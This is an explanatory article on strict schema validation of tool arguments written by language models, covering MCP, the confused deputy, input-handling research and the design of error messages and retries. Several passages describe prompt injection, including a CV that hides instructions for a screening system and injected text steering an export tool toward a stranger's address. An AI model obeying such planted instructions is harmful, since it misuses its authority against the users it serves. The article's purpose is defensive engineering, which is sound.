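# Strict schema validation of tool arguments written by language models

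## How a language model calls a tool

Strict schema validation of tool arguments is a safeguard for software that lets a language model take actions. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, produces only text. To send an e-mail or query a database, it writes a request in an agreed format, and ordinary software carries the request out. This request, known as a *tool call*, names a function (the tool) and supplies its input values, or *arguments*. Validation checks the arguments against a *schema*, a machine-readable description of what the tool accepts, before the tool runs, and rejects the call if they do not match. A *strict schema* allows only the fields it lists and limits each to the narrowest type and range the tool needs.

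A tool call can contain bad arguments because the model made a mistake, or because it read text from someone who wants to misuse the tool and that person chose the arguments. A schema handles mistakes better than attacks. Following a call from the model to the running code helps show why.

### The path of a call

A language model proposes a tool call, and the application is responsible for running it. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, a guide for developers who build on Claude, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." Google's *Function calling with the Gemini API* describes the same division of labour.

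The application first sends the model the user's message and a list of tools, each with a name, a plain-language description and a schema. According to *Function calling*, OpenAI's guide for the GPT models, these declarations go into the system message, the standing instructions that accompany the conversation. The model therefore receives the schema as text, and a field's description serves as a hint about what to write there. The model has little other information about the tool. Anthropic notes that Claude receives only the schema and, later, the result, never the tool's code.

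The model may answer in prose or call a tool. If it calls a tool, its output contains the tool's name and arguments. The application has to parse that text (turn it into values a program can use), find the function with that name and run it. The code that runs the function is the *executor*. Before it runs, a *validator* may check the arguments against the schema and accept or reject the call. The result, or an error message, goes back into the conversation, where the model reads it and either answers the user or calls another tool. One response can contain several calls, so each has an identifier that lets the application match results to calls.

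This loop doesn't require developers to validate the arguments. OpenAI's sample horoscope program parses them and passes the star sign to the function without validating it, which is fine for a horoscope.

Anthropic runs a few tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and the application usually sees a call to one of these tools only after the call has finished. A developer's validator can therefore stop only the calls that the developer's own software handles. Anthropic says that tools that run in the developer's software make up the vast majority of tool-use traffic.

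### JSON and the example tool

Models usually write their arguments in JSON, which the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) defines in its standard *The JavaScript Object Notation (JSON) Data Interchange Format*. JSON has four simple types of value (strings of text, numbers, true-or-false values and null) and two that hold other values: arrays, which are ordered lists, and objects, which are sets of named fields. The arguments of a tool call normally form one object.

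Take an invented tool, `export_report`, in a company's sales assistant. It fetches a stored report, saves a copy as a file in one particular folder, and e-mails that copy to one person with a covering note. A developer in a hurry might declare it like this:

```json
{
  "name": "export_report",
  "description": "Save a report as a file and e-mail it to one person.",
  "parameters": {
    "type": "object",
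    "properties": {
      "report_id":   { "type": "string", "description": "R- and six digits" },
      "output_file": { "type": "string", "description": "A file in the exports folder" },
      "format":      { "type": "string", "description": "pdf or csv" },
      "recipient":   { "type": "string", "description": "An e-mail address" },
      "note":        { "type": "string", "description": "Text of the covering note" }
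    },
    "required": ["report_id", "output_file", "format", "recipient", "note"]
  }
}
```

Suppose a user asks the assistant to send Dana the September sales report as a PDF. A correct call is:

```json
{
  "name": "export_report",
  "arguments": {
    "report_id": "R-004821",
    "output_file": "september-sales.pdf",
    "format": "pdf",
    "recipient": "dana@example.com",
    "note": "Hi Dana, here are the September sales figures."
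  }
}
```

The model took the report number and Dana's address from the results of earlier calls, perhaps a search of the report archive and a lookup in the address book, and it made up the file name and the note. So even in this routine, successful case, most of the argument text did not come from the user.

### What a schema can check

The `parameters` part of the declaration is written in JSON Schema, which the JSON Schema project describes as a language for annotating and validating JSON documents. The descriptions in the example are annotations. They inform the model or a human reader, and a validator does not enforce them. The types and the list of required fields are constraints, so a validator can check that all five fields are present and that each holds a string. A call with `docx` as its format and "the September one" as its report number would pass.

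Google's documentation has the same gap. It illustrates function calling with a smart lamp whose brightness must be between 0 and 100. The declaration gives the type as integer and mentions the range only in the description, so a brightness of 4,000 fits the schema. The sample code then passes the model's arguments directly to the function. Making a schema strict mostly means moving such limits from the descriptions into the constraints.

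A schema cannot express some limits on a tool's arguments. *JSON Schema* (Dusseault, Wright and Andrews, 2026), a draft standard still in progress, treats a schema as a rule that sorts all possible JSON documents into those that belong to a set and those that do not. A validation keyword may accept or reject a document based only on the schema and the input. This makes the check quick and repeatable, but a validator working from the schema alone cannot find out whether report R-004821 exists, who is asking for it, or what today's date is. An application needs other code to check those things.

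### The Model Context Protocol

A tool and the application that uses it often come from different organisations. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024, is a common standard for connecting them (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). A program that offers tools is an MCP *server*, and the part of the application that communicates with it is a *client*. The *Tools* chapter of the Model Context Protocol's July 2026 specification describes the two main messages. The client sends `tools/list` to get the names, descriptions and schemas of the available tools. To call a tool, it sends `tools/call` with the tool's name and arguments, much as in the call above.

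The November 2024 specification, Model Context Protocol (2024), already required servers to validate all tool inputs, and the 2026 specification repeats the requirement word for word. How many servers comply is a separate question, and it matters because the standard is widely used. The project's announcement of the new version, Model Context Protocol (2026), reported close to half a billion monthly downloads of its main software kits.

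The 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol removed sessions, which had let a server keep track of a client from one call to the next. Each request is now independent. A server that needs to remember something, such as a half-filled shopping basket, can return an identifier, called a handle, which the model copies into the arguments of its next call. The Model Context Protocol project prefers this arrangement because the model can see the handle and pass it between tools, but it also means that the server relies on a value written by the model.

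### Why the arguments are untrusted

Programmers check what a model writes less carefully than what users type into a form. *Secure agent tool usage*, guidance from Amazon Web Services (AWS), warns that a common mistake is to validate the parameters that users supply but not those that the model generates, on the assumption that a model cannot produce malformed output.

Without strict mode, a setting that restricts the model to output that fits the schema, OpenAI promises only "best effort" at matching the schema. A value can also have the right form and still be useless. *Input Validation Errors as Tool Execution Errors* (fredericbarthelet, 2025), a proposal to amend MCP, describes a flight-booking tool called by the programming assistant Cursor. When users named only a day and a month, Cursor consistently filled in the year 2024, which had already passed. It then sent the same call three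 times, because the client did not pass the error message to the model. The dates were in the correct format, so a pattern for dates in the schema could not have caught them. MCP adopted the proposal, and such errors now return to the model as tool results, so it can try to correct the call.

Unlike Cursor's wrong year, which was an accident, *prompt injection* is deliberate. It is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is *direct* when the attacker types the text into the application. For example, a customer might try to persuade a support assistant to export another customer's report. It is *indirect* when the text is in content that the model reads while working for somebody else. The Record, a news site, describes a CV containing hidden instructions for a screening system to approve the candidate. The recruiter is using the system normally and may never see the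 hidden text. In the `export_report` example, such text could be in the archive search results, the address book or the body of the report.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why a model would obey instructions in a CV. Developers can try to detect injected text, train models to prioritize genuine instructions, or mark some passages as data. The agency argues that all of these methods impose a distinction between instructions and data on a technology that does not have one. ITPro's *NCSC issues urgent warning over growing AI prompt injection risks* reports that the agency also warned that prompt injection may never be fully mitigated. That would make it different from SQL injection, an older attack in which text from a web form runs as a database command. If the warning is right, whoever builds the executor should assume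 that an attacker will sometimes choose the arguments.

### The confused deputy

The NCSC recommends thinking of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". The phrase goes back to *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), an article about an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

Tymshare's users could run a compiler, a program that translates source code, and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so the operators gave it permission to write there. The billing records were in the same directory. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had permission to write to that directory, and the output overwrote the billing records. The user had no right to overwrite that file, but the compiler used its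 own permission to do so on the user's behalf. A *confused deputy* is a program that misuses its own authority for someone else in this way.

The file name in that story was a well-formed argument. Hardy considered the checks that the compiler might have made on it and rejected each. The compiler could not refuse to write to other directories, because people had good reasons to write there. It could not refuse its own directory either, since someone with proper access might want output in it. Banning the billing file by name would have left every other sensitive file exposed. Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from two sources, its operators and its user, and had no way to state which it was using. He proposed that the user hand over a *capability* instead of a name, a token that both identifies the file and carries the permission to write to it.

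`export_report` is in a similar position. Its executor can read the report archive, write to a folder and send mail from the company's address, and the values it acts on may come from a stranger. The tool never needs to write outside one folder, so a check can restrict `output_file` to that folder without blocking legitimate exports, whereas such a check would have severely limited the Tymshare compiler. Hardy's objection still holds for `recipient`, because people have good reasons to send reports to many different addresses.

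Handles in the Model Context Protocol (MCP) raise the same issue. The MCP specification says that a server that identifies its callers should treat a handle as a name, not as a capability, and should check on every call that the caller has a right to whatever the handle refers to. This check, which decides whether a caller may perform a given action on a given object, is called *authorisation*.

### Well formed, safe, allowed

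A check in front of a tool can test up to three things: whether the call is well formed, whether it is safe for the code that runs it, and whether the user allowed it. A call can pass one of these tests and fail another. If the user asks for a Word document and the model writes `docx` as the format, the call matches the user's request, but the tool cannot process it. An `output_file` that leads out of the exports folder is still a string, which is all that the hurried declaration above requires, yet running the call could overwrite something important. A call with a valid report number, a harmless file name and a stranger's address in `recipient` is well formed and runs without trouble, but it sends the September figures to the wrong person.

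Schemas are designed to check the form of a tool call's arguments. They can also partly check whether the call is safe, depending on how narrow a field's range of legitimate values is and what the executor does with those values. They mostly can't check whether the user permitted the call, because the validator compares the arguments with the schema, and neither contains the user's request. AWS therefore lists authorisation as a separate control alongside schema checks, and says it should consider both the identity of the agent (the model together with the software that runs its tools) and the user it is acting for.

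## Why reject a bad argument before the tool runs

The case for checking a tool call before running it is mainly about costs. It has four premises:

1. Some of the arguments that a model writes will be bad.
2. A validator can recognise some of the bad ones from the arguments alone.
3. A side effect (a lasting change, such as a saved file or a sent e-mail) is harder to undo than to prevent.
4. The model can retry a rejected call cheaply.

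If all four hold, a tool should refuse any call it can recognise as bad before it starts work. This is worthwhile even if the validator misses some bad calls, as long as rejecting the ones it catches is better, on average, than running them.

The premise that some arguments will be bad is easy to accept. Cursor's wrong year is one example. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-4o-mini, a small, old OpenAI model, wrote at least one call that failed schema validation in 79 of 175 runs. Better models presumably make fewer such mistakes, but an attacker can still supply a bad value through text they read. The other three premises hold only for some tools and some arguments.

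### What a validator can recognise

Researchers in *language-theoretic security*, or LangSec, have studied how to recognise bad input. Len Sassaman and Meredith Patterson began to formalise the subject in 2009 and wrote several articles on it with Sergey Bratus of Dartmouth College. They treat the inputs that a program should accept as a formal language, which is a set of strings with a rule for membership. A JSON Schema is a rule of this kind. Any code that reads input is then a *recogniser*, even if its programmer didn't think of it as one, because it accepts some strings and rejects others.

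In *The Halting Problems of Network Stack Insecurity* (2011), Sassaman, Patterson and colleagues argued that attacks through crafted input exploit a gap between what the recogniser accepts and what the programmer expected. The rest of the program then processes data it wasn't designed to handle. A LANGSEC page of slogans sums up their advice as "Full Recognition Before Processing!"

Checking whether an input belongs to a language gets harder as the language gets more complex. A program can check "R- and six digits" by reading from left to right with a small, fixed amount of memory. Nested structures such as JSON objects need more memory because the program has to track which brackets are still open. For the most complex languages, no algorithm can always decide whether an input belongs. The 2011 article recommends staying well below that level of complexity, and describes JSON as arguably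 the closest existing format to what it recommends for exchanging nested data.

Tool calls therefore start with an advantage, but a tool can lose it by accepting a richer language inside a string. The 2026 Model Context Protocol specification includes an example tool, `execute_sql`, that declares its two arguments, a region and a database query, as plain strings. A validator can confirm that the query is a string, but it can't tell whether the query reads one row or deletes a table. A parser can check whether a query is grammatical, although no general procedure can decide what an arbitrary program will do. Sassaman and colleagues went slightly too far when they considered general validation of SQL hopeless because recursive queries let it express any computation. They propose defining the small, safe part of SQL that an application needs and building a parser for only that part. The `export_report`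 tool restricts its input further by taking a report number instead of a query.

Other arguments are bad only in context. A schema cannot catch these, but other code can check them before the tool acts. In fredericbarthelet's flight-booking example, ordinary code compares the date with today's before the tool books a flight. Some faults, such as a mail server rejecting a message, appear only when the tool runs.

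MCP's rule that servers must validate all tool inputs is best read in this wider sense, since the specification counts out-of-range values and past dates as validation errors. Servers must also control access, limit the rate of calls and sanitise tool outputs. But the full rule on validation is "Validate all tool inputs", which doesn't specify how thorough the validation must be, so a server that only checked that all five arguments of `export_report` are strings could claim to follow it.

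In *The Seven Turrets of Babel* (2016), Momot, Bratus and colleagues examined 47 security flaws that the maintainers of OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, had reported between January 2015 and June 2016. They estimated that better input handling would have prevented 35 of them, and attributed 11 of those 35 to code that processed invalid input or failed to reject input already known to be invalid. The researchers advocate this approach and made these judgements in hindsight, and OpenSSL reads far more complex formats than a five-field JSON object. Still, their estimate suggests that mishandled input can account for most of the flaws even in a library written by security specialists.

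### Checking everything before doing anything

Suppose the executor of `export_report` checks each argument only when it needs it. It fetches the report and saves a copy in the exports folder, then stops with an error because `recipient` contains "Dana" instead of an e-mail address. The error leaves the copy in the folder. Momot and colleagues use the term *shotgun parsing* for scattering checks through the code that does the work, "throwing a cloud of checks at the input". By the time a check fails, the program has acted on part of a bad input, and its state is hard to predict.

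King (2019) explains in the essay *Parse, don't validate* that a program that finds a fault in its input late may have to reverse what it has already done. A database can often do this by grouping changes into a transaction and cancelling them together, but an e-mail system generally cannot take back a message. King recommends dividing the program into two phases, parsing and execution, so that bad input can cause a failure only during parsing.

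The essay's title refers to the difference between validating data and parsing it. A function that only validates raises an error if something is wrong and otherwise returns nothing. The code after it still works with the raw data, so a programmer can forget the check or delete it without any visible effect. A function that *parses*, in King's sense, returns a new value of a narrower type. For `export_report`, it could turn the raw JSON into an `ExportRequest` whose format can only be PDF or CSV. If the executor accepts only an `ExportRequest`, a program that accidentally omits the check won't compile. King writes in Haskell, whose compiler enforces such types strictly. King concedes that in a language without that enforcement, developers need extensive tests to keep the parsing and the processing consistent.

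Early rejection also assures the caller that nothing has happened yet. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) tested agents on tools that could act and then report a failure. The baseline simply retried and often repeated actions that had already succeeded, producing duplicate messages in a customer-activation task and duplicate records in an invoicing task. A wrapper that checked the state of the outside system before allowing a retry reduced the duplicates. An export that fails halfway creates the same problem, since a second attempt may send the recipient a second copy. After an early rejection, the application can retry with corrected arguments without checking whether the first call took effect.

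The premise about side effects is weaker for tools that only read data. If a model asks a weather service about a city that doesn't exist, letting the call fail does little harm. But a bad argument to such a tool can still expose data that the user has no right to see, and nobody can undo that disclosure.

### What rejection costs

Suppose a model writes 100 malformed calls to `export_report` (all numbers here are invented). If the tool rejects them, having the model read the error message and rewrite the call costs $0.02 each time, or $2 for one retry per call. If the tool runs them instead, five each cause $50 of damage, perhaps in staff time spent finding and restoring an overwritten file, for a total of $250.

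| What happens to the 100 calls (invented figures) | Retries | Damage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool runs all of them | $0 | $250 | $250 |
| The validator rejects all of them, and every retry is correct | $2 | $0 | $2 |
| The validator rejects all of them, and five retries are valid but wrong | $2 | $250 | $252 |

Rejecting all 100 malformed calls saves $248 if the retries are correct, even though 95 of the calls would have done no damage. More generally, if a retry costs *c* and a malformed call has probability *p* of causing damage *D*, rejection saves money when *c* is less than *p* × *D*. Here *c* is $0.02 and *p* × *D* is 0.05 × $50, or $2.50. At these prices, rejection would break even if only one malformed call in 2,500 caused damage.

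The comparison understates the advantage in one respect, because many of the 95 harmless calls would have failed inside the tool anyway, and the model would have had to retry them too. Checking five short strings also takes far less computation than the model needs to write them. Momot and colleagues quote a remark from 1973 that a well-formedness check before each operation could take more computation than the useful work, which was a reasonable worry about small operations inside a program.

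If five of the new calls pass the check and still do $50 of damage each, for example by overwriting a different file, they cancel the whole benefit of rejection, as the last row of the table shows. At these prices, the argument for rejection depends much less on what a retry costs than on what the model writes in it.

### The robustness principle

An old maxim among internet engineers seems to recommend the opposite of strict checking. Allman (2011), in *The Robustness Principle Reconsidered*, quotes Jon Postel's version from 1981: "Be conservative in what you do, be liberal in what you accept from others." Postel was writing about TCP, one of the internet's basic protocols, and wanted programs written by different people to work together. Thomson and Schinazi (2023), in *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, trace the principle to an earlier specification, from January 1980. There it follows an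 acknowledgment that people may interpret the specification differently, so it was partly advice for coping with imperfect documents.

Under the principle, `export_report` would accept "PDF", ".pdf" or "Pdf document" and export the report. This has some merit, since the user wants a report and doesn't care how the model spelled the format.

Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus (2012), in *A Patch for Postel's Robustness Principle*, replied that programmers had misread Postel. They quote another specification from January 1980, under which programs should accept any message they could interpret and "not object to technical errors where the meaning is still clear". Read strictly, this does not permit programs to accept an ambiguous message. A 1989 restatement of the principle also included a warning to engineers to assume that the network was full of malevolent senders. The paper's proposed amendment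 to the principle begins, "Be definite about what you accept."

They and Allman agree that programs should check what users type, data from cooperating services, and even the parameters of functions. A tool's arguments are function parameters. Sassaman and colleagues add that "Authentication is no substitution for recognition", meaning that a program shouldn't skip its checks because it knows where a message came from. A company's own model, connected over a secure channel, can still send a bad argument. They also say that trust in data should rest only on recognition, which goes too far for tool calls, because a well-formed address is no evidence that the user wanted to write to it.

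Writing for the Internet Architecture Board, which oversees the internet's technical design, Thomson and Schinazi are more concerned that faults spread and become permanent when programs silently accept faulty input. In TLS, the protocol that encrypts web traffic, some widely deployed servers closed the connection if a client's opening message ended with an empty extension. The makers of client software had to arrange their messages to avoid the bug instead of getting the servers fixed. Thomson and Schinazi recommend "virtuous intolerance", which means that a program should fail visibly and send an explicit error message to whoever made the mistake. The board's older guidance had advised programs to discard faulty input silently when in doubt.

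This argument applies only in part to language models. Thomson and Schinazi expect an error message to reach a developer, who fixes the software permanently. A model may correct its next call within seconds, but the correction normally lasts only as long as the conversation, so the model may repeat the mistake in a later one. For a lasting improvement, the tool's developer has to read the record of rejected calls and rewrite the field descriptions or the schema. Thomson and Schinazi also accept that flexibility may help when people supply the input, as with hand-written web pages, and they limit their advice to systems that can be updated. The board's approval was broad but not unanimous, because some engineers doubted that the guidance fits every situation.

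How much harm tolerance does also depends on what the program does with an unexpected value. In the 1989 document's example, a program should log an error code that the specification doesn't list, without breaking. That works because the program can carry on without understanding the code, but an export tool can't produce a file in a format it doesn't know.

### Repair and rejection

A tool can also repair a bad value instead of accepting or rejecting it. Suppose `export_report` had a field for the maximum number of pages, and the model wrote the string `"12"` where the schema requires the number 12. Converting the string to a number loses nothing, because the string can stand for only one whole number. Changing "PDF" to "pdf" is equally safe as long as the tool has only one PDF format. These *lossless* repairs correct technical errors with a clear meaning, the kind described in the 1980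 specification.

Changing `docx` to `pdf`, replacing "the September one" with `R-004821`, and correcting a misspelled address to the nearest one in the address book are all guesses. Each produces a valid value but makes a decision that the user may have wanted to make. Some changes that look like formatting are also guesses. `03/04/2026` means 3 April to a British reader and 4 March to an American one, and "12,5" may mean twelve and a half or contain a misplaced comma.

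Whether a repair is lossless depends on the whole schema, not just the value. Sassaman, Patterson and Bratus similarly point out that one has to know which network messages are possible to know what a given message could be confused with. If the pages field accepted either a number or a chapter name, `"12"` could be a chapter called 12, and converting it to a number would be a guess. If the company later added a second, archival PDF format, "PDF" might no longer identify one option. A developer who allows repairs therefore has to review them whenever the schema changes.

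*Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (2026) describes a system that combines rejection with repair. A "schema gate" rejects calls with missing fields, wrong types or values outside a fixed list. The system then tries to repair the rejected call within a fixed budget. It asks a language model for a correction only if other repairs fail and it has diagnosed the arguments as the problem. Every repaired call goes through the gate again before it runs.

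The final check after a repair is necessary because a repair can introduce a new fault, and an attacker who knows the repair rules could write a value that becomes harmful only after the repair. But the check can confirm only that the result has the right form. If a model replaces "the September one" with the number of the August report, the call still passes. It is therefore reasonable to let code make and record the lossless repairs, and to send everything else back to the model that has the conversation in its context, or to the user.

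### What to tell the model

To correct a rejected call, the model needs the validator's explanation of what was wrong. MCP has two ways to report a failure. A *protocol error* goes to the client and may never reach the model. A *tool execution error* comes back as an ordinary tool result, marked `isError: true`, which the client normally passes on to the model.

The 2024 version of the Model Context Protocol listed invalid arguments among the protocol errors. The June 2025 version listed "invalid arguments" as protocol errors and "invalid input data" as tool execution errors, and developers had little basis for telling them apart. In August 2025, fredericbarthelet proposed merging the two as "input validation errors" and treating them as tool execution errors (SEP-1303). The November 2025 specification, Model Context Protocol (2025), adopted the change. Under it, clients should give tool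 execution errors to the model and may also pass on protocol errors, though the model is less likely to recover from those. An unknown tool name is still a protocol error.

In the proposal's example, a server using the old method responds to a past flight date with error code -32602 and "Invalid params". With the new method, it returns a message that dates must be in the future and that today is 8 August 2025. The model then changes the flight date from 12 December 2024 to 12 December 2025. Including today's date matters as much as stating the rule, because a model can't reliably determine the date unless something in the conversation supplies it.

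Developers can also build this loop outside MCP. A test program in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* (2026), a study of nine models, checks the model's JSON, adds any validation errors to the conversation and prompts the model again. By default it sets the temperature, which controls how much the model's output varies, to zero. At that setting a model tends to give the same answer to the same input, so any change in the second attempt comes mainly from the error text.

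A useful error message names the invalid field, states the rule its value broke, and supplies any fact the model lacked. It lists every fault at once, so that the model doesn't need a separate retry for each, and makes clear that the tool has done nothing yet. If the model may not have a correct value, the message should explain how to get one. The MCP specification applies this to handles, such as a shopping basket's identifier. The error for an expired handle should state that it has expired, so that the model can create a new one.

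If the model wrote "the September one" as the report number and `docx` as the format, `export_report` might return:

```json
{
  "isError": true,
  "content": [{
    "type": "text",
    "text": "Call rejected before it ran: no file saved, no e-mail sent. report_id: write R- and six digits. Search the archive for the number or ask the user; do not guess it. format: write pdf or csv. If the user wants another format, ask."
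  }]
}
```

The error message must not reveal the system's internal workings. On AWS's security scale, tools at the lowest level return raw stack traces (lists of the program's internal steps), internal network addresses and details of database structure to the agent. These details don't help a model fix a report number, but they could help an attacker who can read or influence the conversation. The message also shouldn't distinguish between a report that doesn't exist and one that the user may not see, because somebody could then try one number after another to learn which reports exist.

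An error message is safer if it leaves out the rejected value. If hidden text on a web page led the model to write instructions in `report_id`, the validator would reject the value. But an error message that quoted it would put the attacker's instructions back into the conversation, this time inside a result from the company's own tool. The names of unexpected fields carry the same risk, because the model writes those too. MCP's rule that servers must sanitise tool outputs therefore applies to error messages as well as successful results.

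### How often models recover

SEP-1303 predicts that models will complete more tasks and repeat fewer calls if they receive validation errors, but it gives no measurements. Several studies from 2026 measure recovery in related settings.

*What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?* (2026) tested models that write queries in Cypher, a language for graph databases, and get a chance to correct them. The study classified the errors in 239 of the queries that went through correction:

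| Type of error | Queries | Recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Schema violation | 75 | 88% |
| Runtime error | 119 | 49% |
| Type mismatch | 13 | 8% |
| Syntax error | 31 | 0% |

The schema in that study describes the contents of a database, so a schema violation there is closer to a report number that doesn't exist than to a missing JSON field. The rate for type mismatches counts against rejection, because wrong types are among the easiest faults for a JSON validator to catch. But that rate is based on 13 queries, and a whole database query is harder to rewrite than a single argument. Most of the models averaged between 0.03 and 0.50 rounds of correction per query, so retries would add little overhead when averaged over all calls.

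*When to Intervene?* (2026) examined agent errors of all kinds in 727 task records. Agents completed 60.0% of the tasks in which they recovered from every error, 18.0% of those in which they recovered from some, and 20.6% of those in which they recovered from none. These results suggest that fixing one bad call helps little if another error in the same task goes uncorrected. They don't prove that recovery raised the completion rate, because easier tasks may produce both more recoveries and more completions.

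The study also found that agents recovered from 76.0% of later errors when an earlier error in the same task was of the same type, and from 47.5% when the types differed. This is some reason to leave a rejected call and its error message in the conversation, where the model can use them if it meets a similar problem again.

*Same Error, Different Recovery* (2026) is the most direct study of this question. It examines how the way an error reaches the model affects whether it retries, fixes the call or stops, and whether keeping the failed exchange in the conversation matters. It also cites earlier research on Cypher agents in which raw database errors worked about as well as feedback based on the schema. The important steps were detecting the failure and trying again. If this holds for tool arguments, developers can keep error messages short and free of internal details without losing much.

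### Why retries need a limit

Many frameworks retry automatically. According to *Same Error, Different Recovery*, a plugin for Google's Agent Development Kit retries a failed tool up to three times with added guidance, and OpenAI's Agents SDK turns a tool's exception into a message to the model. The test program in *Why Does Structured Output Fail?* also allows three retries by default. Cost is a weak reason to limit retries, because three retries for each of the 100 malformed calls would cost at most $6 at $0.02 per retry.

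Every retry gives the model another chance to write a value that is valid but wrong. When the validator rejects "the September one", the call does no harm. But if the model can't look up the report number and the error message gives only the pattern, it may invent `R-000009`, which matches the pattern. The tool then finds a real report with that number and e-mails it to Dana. The date check in SEP-1303 has the same weakness, because it accepts any future date, even one the user doesn't want to fly on.

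*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* describes an experiment that replaced one argument in a model's first tool call with a wrong value that still fitted the schema. In the 376 runs where at least one call ran and none failed validation, the share of tasks with a wrong final answer rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. Of the 277 tasks that the models had answered correctly without the change, 186 became wrong. Models therefore often failed to notice or correct a wrong argument once it had passed validation. Because the errors were planted, the figures don't measure how often a model makes one while retrying.

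An attacker can benefit from retries too. If injected text has led the model to try to send a report to a stranger, a helpful error message helps the model correct that call just as it would the user's. Rate limits restrict how many calls a runaway loop or a prompt injection can make before a person intervenes, so AWS warns against treating them only as a way to save money.

The right limit on retries depends on the field. A model can safely choose again between `pdf` and `csv` if it knows which one the user wants. A new value for `report_id` or `recipient` should come from a fresh search or from the user, and the application should ask the user after one failed correction instead of letting the model keep trying until a value passes.

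## What makes a schema strict

A validator stops only what its schema excludes. A schema can err by accepting arguments that the tool cannot process safely, such as a format of `docx`, or by rejecting arguments that the tool can process safely, such as a harmless file name that contains a space.

A schema is strict when little or nothing in *A* lies outside *P*. Strictness therefore depends on the tool as well as the schema. A field that accepts any string is strict enough for a tool that counts letters, but too loose for one that runs the string as a command. *P* doesn't depend on what the user wants, so a stranger's address in `recipient` lies in *P* because `export_report` can send mail there.

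Avoiding only one of the two errors is easy, since the schema `true` accepts every JSON value and so never rejects a call wrongly, while `false` accepts nothing and so never accepts one wrongly. Between these extremes, almost every added keyword shrinks *A*, because a call has to satisfy all of them. Suppose that in every 1,000 calls a new rule blocks *u* unsafe calls, each of which would have caused harm *D*, and *s* safe calls, each of which causes a loss *L* when blocked. The rule is worth adding when *u* × *D* exceeds *s* × *L*.

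The loss *L* varies widely between fields. If a rule rejects a file name because it contains a space, the model can pick another name and needs only one retry. But if a rule forbids apostrophes in `recipient`, it rejects the correct address `o'brien@example.com`, and no other value works. The model may drop the apostrophe and send the report to `obrien@example.com`, which could belong to somebody else. Developers can set tight rules for values that the model is free to choose, but rules for values that identify something in the outside world need to accept every real value.

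Sometimes it is better to enlarge *P*. If `export_report` overwrites existing files, any name already in use lies outside *P*, and no schema can exclude those names because the validator can't access the folder. Changing the executor so that it never overwrites a file solves the problem without rejecting any good calls.

### What each keyword excludes

Wright, Andrews and Hutton (2022), in *JSON Schema Validation*, define most of the keywords that limit values in version 2020-12 of JSON Schema, which is now the default in MCP. Applied to `export_report`, with an optional whole-number field `max_pages` added to limit the length of the export, the main ones work like this:

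| Keyword | Example of what it excludes | Example of what still passes |
|---|---|---|
| `type` | A list of addresses in a string field | Any string at all |
| `required` | A call without `recipient` | A call with an empty `recipient` |
| `additionalProperties: false` | A `cc` field that the schema doesn't declare | Any value in a declared field |
| `enum` | `docx`, and also `PDF` in capitals | `csv` when the user wanted `pdf` |
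| `const` | Every value except one | That value, even when it is the wrong choice |
| `pattern` | "the September one" as a report number | A well-formed number that the model invented |
| `minLength`, `maxLength` | A note of 40,000 characters | Any text of a permitted length |
| `minimum`, `maximum` | A limit of 0 or 9,000,000 pages | Any number in the range |

Most keywords that limit a value apply to one type and have no effect on other types. A field with only `"maxLength": 500` rejects a string of 501 characters but accepts any number or object, so each of these limits needs a `type` beside it. `enum` and `const` don't, because they compare the whole value.

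`pattern` takes a regular expression, a compact notation for describing strings. A pattern matches if it fits any part of the value, so `R-[0-9]{6}` accepts a whole paragraph that contains a report number. To cover the entire string, the developer has to anchor the pattern at both ends, as in `^R-[0-9]{6}$`. Even then, programming languages interpret patterns slightly differently. In Python, `$` also matches just before a final line break, so a report number followed by a line break passes. Adding `"maxLength": 8` excludes the extra line break.

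Length limits count characters, not bytes. One character can take four bytes in UTF-8 encoding, so a note of 500 characters may not fit into 500 bytes. Numbers have no limit unless the schema sets one. Wright and colleagues warn that a valid number can be too large for the programming language that handles it.

An object schema accepts undeclared fields unless `additionalProperties` is `false`. Programmers call a schema *open* if it accepts undeclared fields and *closed* if it rejects them. A closed schema catches misspelt optional fields. If the model writes `max_page` instead of `max_pages`, an open schema accepts the call, since `required` doesn't cover optional fields, and the tool exports the whole report.

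This default is easy to forget. In their draft standard, Dusseault and colleagues describe a contact record that must hold exactly one of an e-mail address, a phone number and a postal address. Their schema limits the record to one field but allows fields it doesn't define, so a record containing only a fax number passes.

Spelling mistakes in a schema also weaken it. A 2020-12 validator normally treats an unknown keyword as an annotation, so writing `maxlength` instead of `maxLength` sets no limit. Some validators have a setting that reports unknown keywords, which is worth turning on.

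### Why `format` often checks nothing

JSON Schema's `format` keyword, which is unrelated to the `format` field of `export_report`, marks a string as a date, an e-mail address, a web address or another common kind of value. A developer who writes `"format": "email"` would reasonably expect the validator to reject "Dana".

In JSON Schema version 2020-12, the `format` keyword is only an annotation by default, so it doesn't make a validator reject any values. A validator may offer to enforce `format`, but must leave enforcement off until somebody enables it. Even then, the validator may make only a "best effort" to check each format, or may accept every value. Wright and colleagues attribute these rules to the keyword's uneven treatment in existing software, and they recommend that applications check the meaning of such values themselves.

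An optional part of the standard requires enforcement, and a validator that can't provide it must reject the schema. Even then, the validator checks only the form of a value. For e-mail addresses, whose official rules are long and partly obsolete, it has to do little more than reject strings without an `@`. It doesn't have to check whether the address exists.

A developer who wants a dependable check can add a `pattern`. The pattern `^[^@\s]+@[^@\s]+$` requires text on both sides of a single `@` and forbids spaces. It accepts the apostrophe in O'Brien's address and rejects two addresses in one string. It also rejects a few legal addresses with spaces inside quotation marks, but this matters little to most companies.

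### Rules between fields

Some combinations of values are wrong even though each value is acceptable by itself, such as a CSV export in a file named `september-sales.pdf`. The keyword `dependentRequired` makes one field mandatory when another is present, so a calendar tool can require a start time whenever the call gives an end time. `oneOf` lists several subschemas and accepts a value that fits exactly one of them. `if`, `then` and `else` apply different rules depending on a condition.

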